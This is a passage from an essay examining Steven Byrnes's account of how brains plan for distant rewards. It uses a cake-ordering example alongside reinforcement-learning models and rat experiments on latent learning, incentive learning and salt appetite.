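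But the customer has never ordered this cake before, so she can't have learned its ladder rung by rung. Byrnes's answer is that she learned a general ladder as a small child, because her thoughts about a thing, whatever it was, tended to be more real just before she got it. Once her predictors have learned this pattern, anything she newly likes gets a whole ladder at once.

For this to work, the predictor has to combine what a thought is about with how real it is in a particular way:

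$$\text{predicted valence} = \text{realness} \times \text{value of the thing}$$

With the table's numbers, realness runs from about 0.1 for musing to 1 for lifting the fork. If the customer tries an almond cake and finds it worth 6, musing about it is immediately worth 0.6, a workable plan 3.9 and a phone call 5.4. The thought of a root canal worth −10 gets worse with every step towards it, which matches how people dread things. If the predictor added a fixed bonus for realness instead of multiplying by it, planning a root canal would feel better than idly thinking about one. So Byrnes's rule that a thought's valence is roughly the sum of its concepts' valences can't produce the general ladder on its own.

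Byrnes offers two exercises instead of a rigorous model of this step. In one, readers imagine a very salty cracker and notice that they salivate more as the thought gets more real. In the other, they imagine asking someone on a date and notice their heart rate climbing. These exercises support the idea that the brain registers how real a thought is. They are weaker evidence about valence, because salivation and heart rate are bodily reactions, which Byrnes considers much less important than valence for long-range plans. A racing heart may also mean the person is about to drop the idea.

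### In what sense this is reward shaping

Byrnes describes this step as planning by reward shaping. The comparison fits in that the customer gets a signal of progress when she forms a plan, a week before any sugar arrives. If she goes back to musing, she also loses what she gained by planning. This condition makes shaping safe, because she can't come out ahead by switching back and forth.

The comparison is loose because nobody adds any reward. When the customer moves from considering how to get a cake to having a workable plan, her prediction about the same cake rises from 3.2 to 6.5. If the bakery turns out to be shut, the prediction falls again. The rise is a TD error. It helps the new thought persist and raises the prediction for the thought before it, so considering how to get a cake will seem a little more worthwhile next time.

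A planner that moves only to better-rated thoughts can also get stuck. Suppose the customer dials and learns she faces a forty-minute hold, which lowers the value of phoning from 9 to 7. The previous step, having decided to order, is still worth 8.1, so she hangs up and returns to it without ordering the cake. The ordinary tedium of phone calls wouldn't have this effect, because she would have learned to expect it and the earlier steps would already be worth less.

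### Why not just imagine the cake?

Eli Tyre, the reader whose objection led to the January 2026 revision, compared a vivid daydream of the cake with a trip to a cash machine. At the time, Byrnes defined how real a thought is by how strongly it activates the concept of eating the cake. On that view, a person should choose the daydream over the trip and never eat any cake.

Byrnes replied that something in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, because people can tell which of the two they are having. The predictors can use whatever that signal is, and very early in life they would learn that plans lead to good outcomes more often than fantasies do. His revised account therefore leaves open what realness consists of, although he still thinks strength of activation is probably part of it.

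This explains how a dull plan can beat a vivid daydream, but only if the signal reaches the predictors that estimate valence. People can tell a plan from a daydream, so the information is somewhere in the brain, but it may not reach those predictors. The revision also makes the predictor's task harder. If realness is the strength of activation, a simple predictor does the necessary multiplication automatically, since it multiplies each input by the strength of its connection. If realness is a separate signal, the predictor needs some further way to combine that signal with its other inputs. Otherwise, someone who had just come to like a cake would not immediately fetch a ladder to reach it.

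Byrnes gives two reasons why adults still daydream. Daydreams sometimes lead to plans, so they keep some value, as musing does in the table. They can also trigger innate rewards directly, because hardwired circuits respond to thoughts as well as to events. Both reasons are plausible, but the second weakens his reply to Tyre. If a daydream brings its own reward, it could be more rewarding than a workable plan. Byrnes doesn't specify how large that reward is, so his account is compatible with a person who plans constantly and with one who mostly daydreams.

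In 2025 Byrnes cited a brain-imaging study, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, as apparent support for one of his claims about realness. Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues studied how people tell what they see from what they imagine. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* describes the experiment. Participants in a scanner looked at visual noise while imagining stripes that sloped left or right. Half of the time, the noise contained faint stripes, and participants had to say whether stripes were there. They were more likely to report stripes when they were imagining the same pattern they were looking for, even if there were none.

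Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region near the temples, predicted these mistakes from trial to trial. It seemed to reflect the combined strength of what participants saw and what they imagined. The anterior insula seemed to turn this strength into a yes-or-no judgement, with activity above a threshold counting as real. The researchers have not tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real, so they can't say that its activity causes the judgement. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) reported a consistent result. It tested each participant only once, because people quickly learn that some of the images are real.

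So the brain does seem to use the strength of a signal to judge whether something is really there. At the end of the ladder, this would help the customer tell a fork in front of her from an imagined one. It doesn't help with Tyre's problem, because the daydream and the trip to the cash machine are both imagined, and the daydream probably produces the stronger signal.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026), is closer to what Byrnes needs. It argues that imagination is useful only if it draws on what perception has learned. To judge whether tea-flavoured jelly would taste good, a person has to use their experience of tea and of jelly without believing that they have eaten the two together. The paper considers telling imagination from reality by the amount of sensory detail or by the feeling of deliberate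 control, but neither is reliable, because some imagined scenes are detailed and some come to mind uninvited. It concludes that the brain must weigh several kinds of evidence flexibly. Dijkstra also told Scientific American that plausibility probably matters, since nobody who vividly imagines a pink elephant believes it is real. A check on plausibility might also separate workable plans from fantasies, but these experiments did not test that.

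### Why not think about something else?

A second reader asked why, if the brain just moves to whichever thought has the higher valence, the customer doesn't go from cake to a cosy weighted blanket, then to some other pleasant topic, and never get anything done.

Byrnes replied that it depends on which thoughts are competing. Musing about cake might lose to musing about the blanket if she is tired, or win if she is hungry. A plan to get under the blanket right now would have an advantage over musing about future cake. But actually lying under the blanket wouldn't hold her attention for long, because most of the pleasure comes at the start.

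The ladder strengthens this reply. In the table, a customer with a workable plan is at 6.5, while an idle thought about something she likes just as much starts at 1, so it can't displace the plan. She should therefore be harder to distract once she has the phone in her hand than while she is musing. Researchers could test this by interrupting people at different stages of an errand. A rival plan could still displace hers if it is just as far along, for example if she is tired and the bed is already made.

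Each thought is part of the input from which the cortex produces the next, so thoughts about cake tend to bring up more thoughts about cake. This explains why a train of thought stays on one subject, but it also makes planning depend heavily on the world model. Valence can favour "phone the bakery" only after that thought has occurred to the person who wants cake. If she stops to answer an email, the plan may keep its value, but something still has to bring it back to mind. Byrnes holds that the cortex gradually learns to produce thoughts that get a high valence. That can't fully explain why she thinks of phoning a bakery she has never phoned, because she must already know, or be able to work out, that a phone call is a way to get a cake.

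## How an agent can know that an order today brings a cake next week

The customer's liking for cake can make her want to phone the bakery only if she already has some reason to think the call will bring a cake. She has never phoned this bakery, so she can't have learned this by phoning it. According to Byrnes, this knowledge is part of her world model, which she builds by predicting what comes next. For this explanation to hold, an agent must be able to learn what leads to what without being rewarded for it, and to combine that knowledge with a value it learned elsewhere.

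### Learning what follows what

An agent can learn to predict without reward because its next observation gives it the correct answer. If the doorbell rings and the customer expects her neighbour but finds a courier with a parcel, she can correct her expectation at once, whether or not she wanted the parcel.

Sutton and Pinette (1985), in *The Learning of World Models By Connectionist Networks*, built a small network that learned a maze in this way. At each step $t$ the network received a list $x_t$, with a 1 for its present location and a 0 for every other location. From this it computed a forecast $z_t$ of how often it would be at each location from then on, with later visits counting for less:

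$$z_t \approx x_t + \gamma x_{t+1} + \gamma^2 x_{t+2} + \dots$$

One step later, the network compared its two latest forecasts and adjusted its connections in proportion to the error:

$$\text{error} = x_t + \gamma z_{t+1} - z_t$$

This is the TD error with a location in place of the reward. Once an agent finds out what each location is worth, it can get the value of any state by multiplication:

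$$V(s) = \sum_j z_j(s)\, r_j$$

Here $z_j(s)$ is the forecast for location $j$ when the agent is in state $s$, and $r_j$ is the reward at $j$. In the four-state cake chain, with a discount factor of 0.9, the idle thought comes three steps before the cake at the door, so the forecast is $0.9^3$, or 0.729. If the cake is worth 10, the idle thought is worth 7.29. TD learning approached this value only after many cakes. If the customer tries a different cake at a party and finds it worth 6, the idea of ordering that one is worth 4.37 straight away, provided she knows the steps are the same.

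Researchers call a set of such forecasts a *successor representation*. The forecasts reflect what the agent usually does, so someone who has never ordered anything in advance would have no forecast of a cake after a phone call. To plan an order, she needs knowledge of single steps that she can combine in a new sequence.

Sutton and Pinette also tested what happens when the agent can't observe part of a sequence. In a world with four locations, the first always led to the second and the second to the third. With a discount factor of 0.5, the network had learned a link of about 0.5 from the first location to the second and another from the second to the third. When they removed all input at the second location, the network instead learned a single link of about 0.25 from the first to the third, which kept its forecasts from the visible locations almost unchanged. It could do this because it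 kept a fading record of recent inputs. But the gap lasted only one step, and the link would halve in strength with every further step, so this method would not work over a week of short steps.

In a larger maze, the network first wandered at random without any reward. Sutton and Pinette then put a reward at one location and added a learner that could use the network's forecasts. The learner solved the maze much faster than it did without the earlier wandering. Sutton and Pinette designed this test to resemble a famous experiment on rats.

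### Rats that explored before there was food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and the third found food only from day 11 on. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, on day 12 the third group did as well as the group that had found food every day, although it had eaten in the maze only once. Ormrod (2008) notes that the third group then did better than the group that had found food every day. Psychologists call this *latent learning* because the rats' behaviour hardly showed what they had learned until there was food to find.

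Simple TD learning has trouble with such a sudden change. One meal would raise the value of only the last stretch of the maze, and an eligibility trace would credit that day's wrong turns along with the right ones.

However, the rats may not have learned without reward. The groups without food also improved somewhat, and *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward. The rats could have learned the route from that reward in the ordinary way, then hurried once there was food. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for learning without any reward than for learning that rats' behaviour doesn't reveal.

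Rats that explore a maze also get used to being in it, which might help them later even if they learn nothing about its layout. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment in which Karn and Munn varied rats' early experience. One group had no time in the maze before the food arrived, and two groups got used to confinement without exploring. Another explored for five days, with each trial ending where the food would later be. These differences significantly affected how the rats learned once there was food, as we would expect if rats learn forecasts from the paths they take. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models, too, can benefit from exploring without reward.

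Tolman and Honzik's rats learned the route before they learned about the food. Experimenters can also try to teach a rat about the food separately, by placing the rat in the box at the end of a runway and feeding it there. The psychologist Kenneth Spence predicted that such a rat would run faster on its first rewarded trip down the runway. The evidence for this is mixed. *Incentive and frustration effect of direct goal placements* (Porter, Madison and Swatek, 1971) describes several early attempts to confirm the prediction as not very successful, including one by Gonzalez and Diamond in 1960. A 1968 experiment by Porter's own group did confirm it.

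Porter and colleagues then tried again with 44 rats that had already explored the runway. They placed each rat over the food cup 10 or 60 times, with or without food in it. On the first run afterwards, rats with 60 fed placements covered the last stretch at 0.43 feet per second, compared with 0.28 for rats with 10. The number of placements made no significant difference when the cup was empty. It also made no significant difference to how fast the fed rats left the start box.

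The rats may have combined "the runway leads to the box" with "the box has food", or some of the food's value could have spread to similar surroundings, as Spence himself thought, since the end of the runway looks more like the box than the start does. The result reversed when the researchers put new rats down 12 inches from the cup, so that they had to run to it. The rats with 60 fed placements then ran at 0.53 feet per second, against 1.00 for the other group. Porter and colleagues suggested that the slower rats had learned to run a short way and then pause, but the record of where the rats turned back did not support this.

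Adams and Dickinson's experiment provides better evidence. Their rats pressed a lever less once the pellets it delivered had become linked to nausea. Nothing about the lever resembled being ill, so resemblance can't explain why they pressed less.

### Practising in imagination

An agent with a model can also use it to train its values. Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented results from a family of programs called Dyna. After each real step, a Dyna program updates its model, values and policy, then takes some imagined steps. For each imagined step, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the next state and the reward, and applies the same learning rule it uses for real steps.

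Sutton tested one version in a maze on a six-by-nine grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other move gave 0. The program took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for each real one. With 100, it had usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the program without imagined steps had learned only the last move before the goal, because it learned one more move per trip. With 100 imagined steps, it had already learned which way to go in much of the maze.

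The cake chain shows why. Suppose the agent has eaten one cake, so its model contains all four steps, and it now imagines each step once, starting with the last. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5, as before.

| | A: idle thought | B: plan | C: order placed | D: cake at the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one real cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After four imagined steps | 0.68 | 1.52 | 3.38 | 7.5 |
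| After many imagined steps | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| After four real cakes, with no imagined steps | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

Four imagined steps raise the value of the idle thought more than four real cakes would without them. Sutton's programs chose what to imagine at random, which takes more steps. With enough imagined steps, the values become correct after a single cake. This still wouldn't be practical if the customer's model divided the week into two million moments, so it has to go from "order placed" to "cake arrives on Monday" in one or a few steps.

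On Byrnes's account, thinking an order through would have a similar effect, because the brain's step-by-step corrections also apply to thoughts about imagined events. The customer may therefore find the idea of phoning more attractive after thinking about it a few times, even without eating any more cake.

But an agent can't learn from imagined practice that the world has changed. In another test, Sutton let three Dyna programs learn a long route and then opened a shortcut. Only one found it. That program got an imaginary bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently, and the bonus grew with the square root of the time since it last tried them. Because it kept checking old possibilities, the program collected reward slightly more slowly before the shortcut opened. A customer who relies on her model as the other two programs did might go on ordering from a distant bakery for years after a better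 one opened nearby.

### The objection that people copy their plans

Elias Schmied doubts that people make long-range plans by consulting a model of this kind. In an essay he wrote in 2023 and published in 2026, he uses Byrnes's cake as his main example. He writes that he likes cake too but has never thought of ordering food a week in advance.

Schmied argues that because the cake arrives a week after the call, the brain gets no prediction error or reward when the customer calls that could teach it that calls bring cakes. If she instead deduces this from more general knowledge, Schmied asks how she learned that knowledge. He suspects that the brain never solves this credit assignment problem.

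Students about to finish high school start looking at colleges, which seems like long-term planning. Schmied thinks most of them do it because it is the normal thing to do, or because it fits the kind of person they want to be. He believes all long-range planning is like this, if less obviously.

He concludes that planning is a collection of separate behaviours that people learn from each other. The customer vividly imagines only the eating. She also has a sentence she picked up from others, roughly "if I order food, it will come", and a learned habit of ordering when she thinks about food. These behaviours look goal-directed because, over thousands of years, the ones that brought success also brought status, and other people copied them.

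The step from the delay to copying is the weakest part of this argument. When the cake arrives on Monday and reminds the customer of her order, she can compare it with her prediction. Garcia (1981) concluded from his experiments on taste and illness that learning does not always need an immediate consequence. Even if that is true only of food and illness, the customer can also learn about ordering from cases with short delays, such as a café where the food comes ten minutes after the order. If she has a general concept of ordering, she only has to change the length of the wait.

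She can also be told. When the baker says "we can deliver on Monday", anyone who understands the sentence can immediately add the link between order and cake to their world model. Learning the language took years, but for most of that time the feedback came within seconds. The baker tells her only about deliveries, and she finds the cake attractive because of the slice she ate at the party. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that hearsay has little effect on what people find attractive.

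One of Schmied's readers described how he had planned a move to the UK. He chose a visa, worked backwards from its deadlines to the date he needed to graduate by, and used other applicants' reports to estimate his chances. He wrote his application to suit officials who he thought would score it against a fixed list of criteria. Schmied replied that the reader's knowledge that he needed a visa began as just words he had heard, and that his brain kept them for a social reason, such as wanting to be a diligent person. By contrast, Schmied has often heard the name of the capital of the Congo but never cared enough to remember it.

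That may well explain which facts people remember, but not how this reader worked out a graduation date that nobody had shown him. Copying can supply a method, such as "apply for a visa" or "phone and order", but something still has to select that method for a new purpose. A person who has only ever ordered pizza can order a wheelchair ramp for a visiting aunt. If the aunt cancels her visit, they can cancel the ramp without having seen anyone else do so. A copied routine triggered by a familiar situation would not adjust in this way. A collection of smaller routines might, if some checked whether a purpose still holds and others looked up what it requires. But combining those routines with facts about the world would amount to planning with a model.

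Still, most of the facts in the customer's model, and most of the methods she could think of, come from other people. Someone who grew up without shops would never think of phoning one. Some general habits, such as checking one's reasoning or working backwards from a deadline, may be learned from others too. Schmied may also be right that much of what people call planning is imitation. A student who applies to college because everyone else does might apply just as readily if a degree were worthless, and would then fail the test for a foresighted plan.

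Some of the evidence for model-based planning doesn't bear on this dispute. The rats in the mazes had no one to copy, but their food was never far away. Another reader objected that he could get better at solitaire if he were locked in a room with the cards and the rules. Schmied agreed, because a card game gives quick feedback and his claim is about cases without it.

A test would need a long delay, a new problem and some children who have had nobody to copy. A researcher could tell children that a toy is in a locked box in a certain room, and separately that a certain shape of key opens such boxes. The next day, the children choose one of several objects to take to that room. Only some of them have watched another child solve a similar problem. If planning comes from a model, children who have learned both facts and are old enough to combine them should often choose the key without a demonstration.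 If Schmied is right, they should mostly fail until they have seen someone else plan ahead. Children who already know to pack things for a trip would complicate the result, since they have had years to pick up that habit from their parents. His prediction here seems testable, although Schmied describes ideas as broad as his as "usually not strictly falsifiable".

### A built-in drive for options

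Another proposal is that some far-sighted behaviour needs neither copying nor a model of distant events. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks that animals have a built-in drive to keep their options open and to control what happens to them. Researchers call this quantity *empowerment*. When actions have predictable results, one way to measure it is

$$E(s) = \log_2 N_n(s)$$

where $N_n(s)$ is the number of different states the agent can reach from $s$ in $n$ steps. A cat that can reach eight places has an empowerment of 3, and a cat that a dog has pinned to the floor, with only one place to be, has an empowerment of 0. The drive gives an immediate reward for things that tend to be useful much later, so an animal could prepare for the future without representing it.

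Cannell and Byrnes argued about this using the example of play-fighting. Young animals that play-fight presumably become better at real fighting, but the benefit may come years later, far too late for ordinary reward learning. Cannell describes a young dog and a young cat he watched play. At first, each was about as likely to chase the other. Then the cat learned that wrestling nearly always ended with it pinned, so it began to run and jump to places the dog couldn't reach. Cannell thinks the cat's planning assigns a low value to being pinned, because a pinned cat has few options, and that the cat thereby learns to assign a low value to anything that leads to being pinned. As in Dyna, planning trains the values that guide later choices.

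Byrnes objects that whether something is empowering depends on facts the animal can't know yet. Lock picks may give a person more options in a city, but on a remote mountain they are just extra weight. A newborn bat can't fly and has no way to know that flapping will one day be useful. Yet young bats flap a lot, and human babies don't practise flapping their arms. Byrnes thinks this is because each species has innate drives towards the movements it will need. Cannell replies that an animal has to estimate its options only from what it knows now. He thinks a general drive to gain control of the body would make bats flap and babies flail, because their limbs are built differently.

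Evidence from bats could help settle this. Byrnes assumed that bats practise flapping even when they grow up away from other bats, but he said he hadn't checked. If he's right, a general drive might still explain the practice, since flapping is one of the few movements a wing can make.

Play-fighting is harder for Cannell to explain. A drive for options explains well why the cat tries to escape once the game has started, but not as well why two animals that could ignore each other start a game in which one of them usually ends up pinned. Byrnes thinks that wanting to play is itself an innate drive, and that it evolved because play prepares animals for real fights. He doesn't deny that animals also have more general drives, but he argues that a learner with both kinds would learn faster than one with only a general drive, because the specific rewards would act as shaping.

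Cannell and Byrnes also disagree about why people want social status. This matters for Schmied's account because people who copy each other for approval must already want approval. Cannell thinks children learn to want status by discovering how much their parents' beliefs and decisions affect what they can do. Byrnes thinks the desire is at least partly innate. He argues that if people wanted status only because it is useful, the strength of the desire would not vary with their genes as he believes it does. Cannell answers that genes could have this effect indirectly, for example by making some children more curious and less concerned with control.

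A drive for options could explain why the customer keeps money in the bank, since money can buy almost anything, but not why she spends some of it on this cake. Ordering costs money and commits her to being at home on Monday, so she has fewer options after the call. To make that choice, she needs a specific liking for the cake and some knowledge of how to get it.

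## Acting now for a need that is not felt now

Suppose the customer has a stomach bug on the Monday she plans to phone the bakery. She likes the cake, knows how to order it and expects to be well in a week. But right now the thought of eating makes her feel sick. If people move towards thoughts that feel good, it isn't obvious why she would make the call.

In Byrnes's account, her predictors weakly predict that the call will lead to eating. Because she is nauseous, her hardwired circuits make eating unappealing, so ordering feels slightly repellent. Byrnes suggests two ways she might order anyway. Her learned prediction of valence may be strong enough to outweigh the repulsion. Or she may think of herself as someone with foresight who doesn't get stuck in the moment, and that thought may itself have a high valence. The second suggestion is close to Schmied's view that people plan because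 it fits the kind of person they want to be.

In the earlier example, phoning the bakery had a predicted valence of 9. Suppose her nausea gives eating right now a valence of −20, and the thought of phoning activates the prediction of eating at 0.3 of full strength. The circuits then subtract 6 from the call's valence, leaving 3. This is still positive, but she would choose a nap with a valence of 5 instead. If the thought of being a sensible person adds 3, the call's valence rises to 6 and she phones. If the cake she ordered were in front of her now, the prediction of eating would be at full strength and she would refuse a slice.

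The result depends on how much a prediction of eating weakens when the meal is further away. If the prediction were still at full strength a week ahead, she could hardly order food while nauseous. If there were no prediction that far ahead, her nausea would affect the order only if her valence predictor had learned to take nausea into account. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers trained rats and then changed what their bodies needed.

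### Salt at once, sugar water only after experience

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that came out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted salt water about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. After a second lever appeared, the rat got sugar water, and after a third, it got nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

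After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. One rat went to the spot before the lever came out. The rats treated the other two levers as before. They had never tasted such strong salt water while short of salt, so they could not have learned from experience that they would now like it. Once their salt balance had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less.

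Thirst gave a different result in experiments that Dickinson and Dawson published in 1988 and 1989, as described in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992). Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewarding either action. Only rats that had previously consumed both rewards while thirsty preferred the action that had brought sugar water, the more useful reward for a thirsty rat.

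Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when thirst went away. They let 32 rats try a flavoured sweet drink, either while thirsty or not, and then trained all of them to press a lever for it while thirsty. Before the test, half the rats could drink as much water as they wanted. The lever delivered nothing during the test.

| State when first trying the drink | State at the test | Presses, as a percentage of the last training session |
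|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

Only the rats in the first row pressed significantly less than the others. The rats in the second row were no longer thirsty either, but they kept working for the drink because they had never found out how little they would enjoy it when they weren't thirsty. In another experiment, 36 rats each learned two actions that earned different drinks. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action for the drink they had previously tried while not thirsty. A general loss of interest in the cage would not explain this difference, because it would have affected both actions.

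An animal has to learn from experience what a food or drink is worth to it in a given bodily state, which psychologists call *incentive learning*. Byrnes sees something similar in his children, who get grumpy rather than hungry after missing a meal and are surprised at the first bite by how much they wanted the food.

Incentive learning also affects how we should interpret Adams and Dickinson's experiment, in which rats pressed a lever less after pellets had become linked to nausea. Those rats ate the pellets and fell ill several times, so they could taste the pellets again after the first illness. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson let rats drink sugar water and then made them ill only once, and the rats kept pressing for it until they had tasted it again. *Two Kinds of Motivational State*, a set of lecture notes, concludes that illness directly changes only states such as disgust, while a preference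 changes when the animal encounters the food again.

### Why the distance to the food matters

Byrnes explains the conflict between these results by proposing that a new bodily need can change behaviour in two ways. One is through the valence predictor, whose inputs include feelings such as thirst. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty can therefore learn that this combination is good. If it later thinks of the lever while thirsty, that thought gets a high valence. A rat without this experience has no reason to value the lever more when thirsty.

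The other way is through visceral predictions. The salt lever triggers a prediction of salt in the mouth, whether or not the rat needs any. But the hardwired circuits also monitor the body, and they can apply a rule such as "if short of salt and about to taste some, this is good". The rule needs no practice, and it makes sense that it evolved, since a lack of salt can kill an animal.

There must be a similar rule for thirst, but it did not help the thirsty rats. Byrnes's explanation is that visceral predictions fade within seconds, or after a few distracting steps, while valence predictions extend much further ahead. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, until the salt arrived. In the other experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser, push open a flap and drink. At the lever, the prediction of drinking was too weak for the hardwired circuits to act on. The rat's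 world model contained the fact that pressing brings sugar water, and its hardwired circuits contained the rule that drinking is good when thirsty, but nothing connected the two. Similarly, someone applying for a job to win over the person they love may find the application worth finishing, but their heart won't race while they check its spelling.

A 1992 experiment by Balleine provides a test of this explanation. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food that lay behind a flap. When tested full, they kept pressing the lever but rarely opened the flap. Rats trained while full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. So without any incentive learning, the rats' current hunger affected how often they opened the flap, the action closest to the food, but not how much they pressed the lever.

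The smell of food behind the flap might have caused this difference. But *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how Balleine's group found the same pattern in 1995 without a flap. Rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get a pellet. When the rats were full, they did the second action less straight away, but they did the first action less only after they had eaten pellets while full.

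In 2005, Balleine and colleagues repeated this test with illness. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, with sugar water as the reward in the last session. Immediately afterwards, half received lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar water. The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again after the illness reduced the first action but had no further effect on the second.

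In the sugar session, rats were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, so the results fit Byrnes's claim that visceral predictions fade fast. However, they don't show whether the delay or the extra step is responsible.

Some apparent counterexamples also fit. Robert Rescorla found that a single illness did reduce lever pressing, even though his rats had not tasted the food again. But his apparatus had no flap, so the lever was one step closer to the food. In 1996 Shipley and Colwill found that thirsty rats immediately preferred the action for sugar water. They had used a weaker solution. Dickinson and Balleine got the same result with a weak solution, and suggested that it tastes much like plain water, which the rats had been drinking while thirsty all their lives. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that how much rats changed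 their pressing after eating the food in the new state also depended on how long they had trained.

An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) is harder to explain. They trained rats in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the lever opened the door to the plain water. When the researchers made the rats short of salt and disconnected the lever, the rats' pressing did reflect their need for salt. This seems to contradict Byrnes, because the rats had to walk from the lever to the water. However, the two groups pressed equally often, so the rats can't have been pressing because the lever brought salt.

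Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt. Their hardwired circuits then gave a positive valence to whatever they were thinking of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious option. This explains why the groups did not differ. It also means that a bodily need can make an animal more active without directing it to the action that would satisfy the need.

Byrnes says another explanation of these experiments is possible. Robinson and Berridge's rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point while eating slightly salty food. If so, their valence predictors might have generalised from that experience, which would explain the result without visceral predictions. He considers this less likely, but worth checking.

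### The watermelon

An experience Dickinson had in Sicily illustrates the same gap between near and far. One afternoon he ate watermelon, and that evening he drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only when he was close enough to see the melons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

Byrnes originally proposed that the distant thought of watermelon reached Dickinson's valence predictor, which still gave it a high value, but barely reached his nausea predictor. On this account, gagging then trained the valence predictor to give watermelon a low value, so Dickinson would not have set off for watermelon a second time.

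In January 2026 Byrnes added that this was too simple. After gagging, Dickinson would have felt sick at the mere thought of watermelon, as well as judging it a bad idea. This is a bodily reaction to something distant, so some visceral predictions in people must reach further than Byrnes had said. He offers two possible reasons. The brain may have several nausea predictors that differ in sensitivity, so that one can teach another. Or the predictors may first have learned from signals that only real food produces, such as certain smell signals, and gagging then let them learn from signals that imagination also produces.

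The correction fits the example of ordering cake while nauseous, which requires a prediction of eating to extend a week ahead. But it makes the theory harder to test, because if that range depends on the species, the bodily reaction and the person's past experience, Byrnes can explain most results after the fact. The customer's reluctance could also come from her valence predictor alone, since she has probably been nauseous around food before and may have learned that nausea and food go badly together. The experiments on rats support a difference between near and far, but for people Byrnes relies mainly on everyday examples like the cake order.

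### Predicting a taste and then valuing it

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, explain the salt experiment differently. They first point out that TD learning would store a negative value for the salt lever, because salt had always been disgusting. That value contains no information about why the lever was bad, so it would stay negative until the rat tasted salt in its new state.

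Robinson and Berridge use a formula from an earlier paper that adjusts the learned value for the state of the brain and body:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = r_t + \log \kappa + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the learned value of the lever's immediate outcome, and $\kappa$ depends on the animal's current state. In the state in which the rat was trained, $\kappa$ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the learned value is −4 and nothing of value follows the salt. If $\kappa$ rises to 400, its natural logarithm is about 6, and the lever's value becomes about 2. Multiplying the learned value by $\kappa$ would not make it positive, because a negative number times a positive one is still negative.

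Dayan and Berridge point out that the formula describes the change without explaining how the brain brings it about. The adjustment has to apply to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever, so the brain must know which taste each lever predicts. They therefore propose that the lever brings to mind the taste of salt, as distinct from the disgust that used to come with it, and that the brain values this taste according to its present state. For an outcome that follows immediately, one can write this as

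$$V(\text{cue}, m) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{cue})\, u(o, m)$$

where $o$ is an outcome, $m$ is the state of the body, and $u(o, m)$ is how good that outcome is in that state. The probability that the lever brings salt stays the same when the rat becomes short of salt, but $u$ changes from −4 to 2.

Dayan and Berridge call this model-based learning. Byrnes's explanation has much the same structure, in that the brain predicts the taste and then values it according to the body's needs. He objects to the name because it covers both a learned model of the world and an innate rule about salt, which are very different things. Dayan and Berridge themselves cite a finding that supports this distinction. Rats whose neocortex had been surgically removed could still use what they had learned about salt when they came to need it, so revaluing salt doesn't require the neocortex.

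The two accounts differ more clearly over why rats have to taste a food again before they change how often they press a lever. Dayan and Berridge discuss a proposal by Daw, Niv and Dayan that a rat may be able to work out that sugar water is now worth more, but is uncertain because the state is new to it. Its habits aren't subject to this uncertainty, so they control its behaviour until a taste removes the uncertainty. The rat is less uncertain about a cue such as the salt lever, because it doesn't have to judge whether its own action will produce the outcome. The experiments with two actions fit Byrnes's explanation more easily, because the last action changed immediately even though it was as much the rat's own as the first. The uncertainty account could still explain this result if each extra step adds uncertainty.

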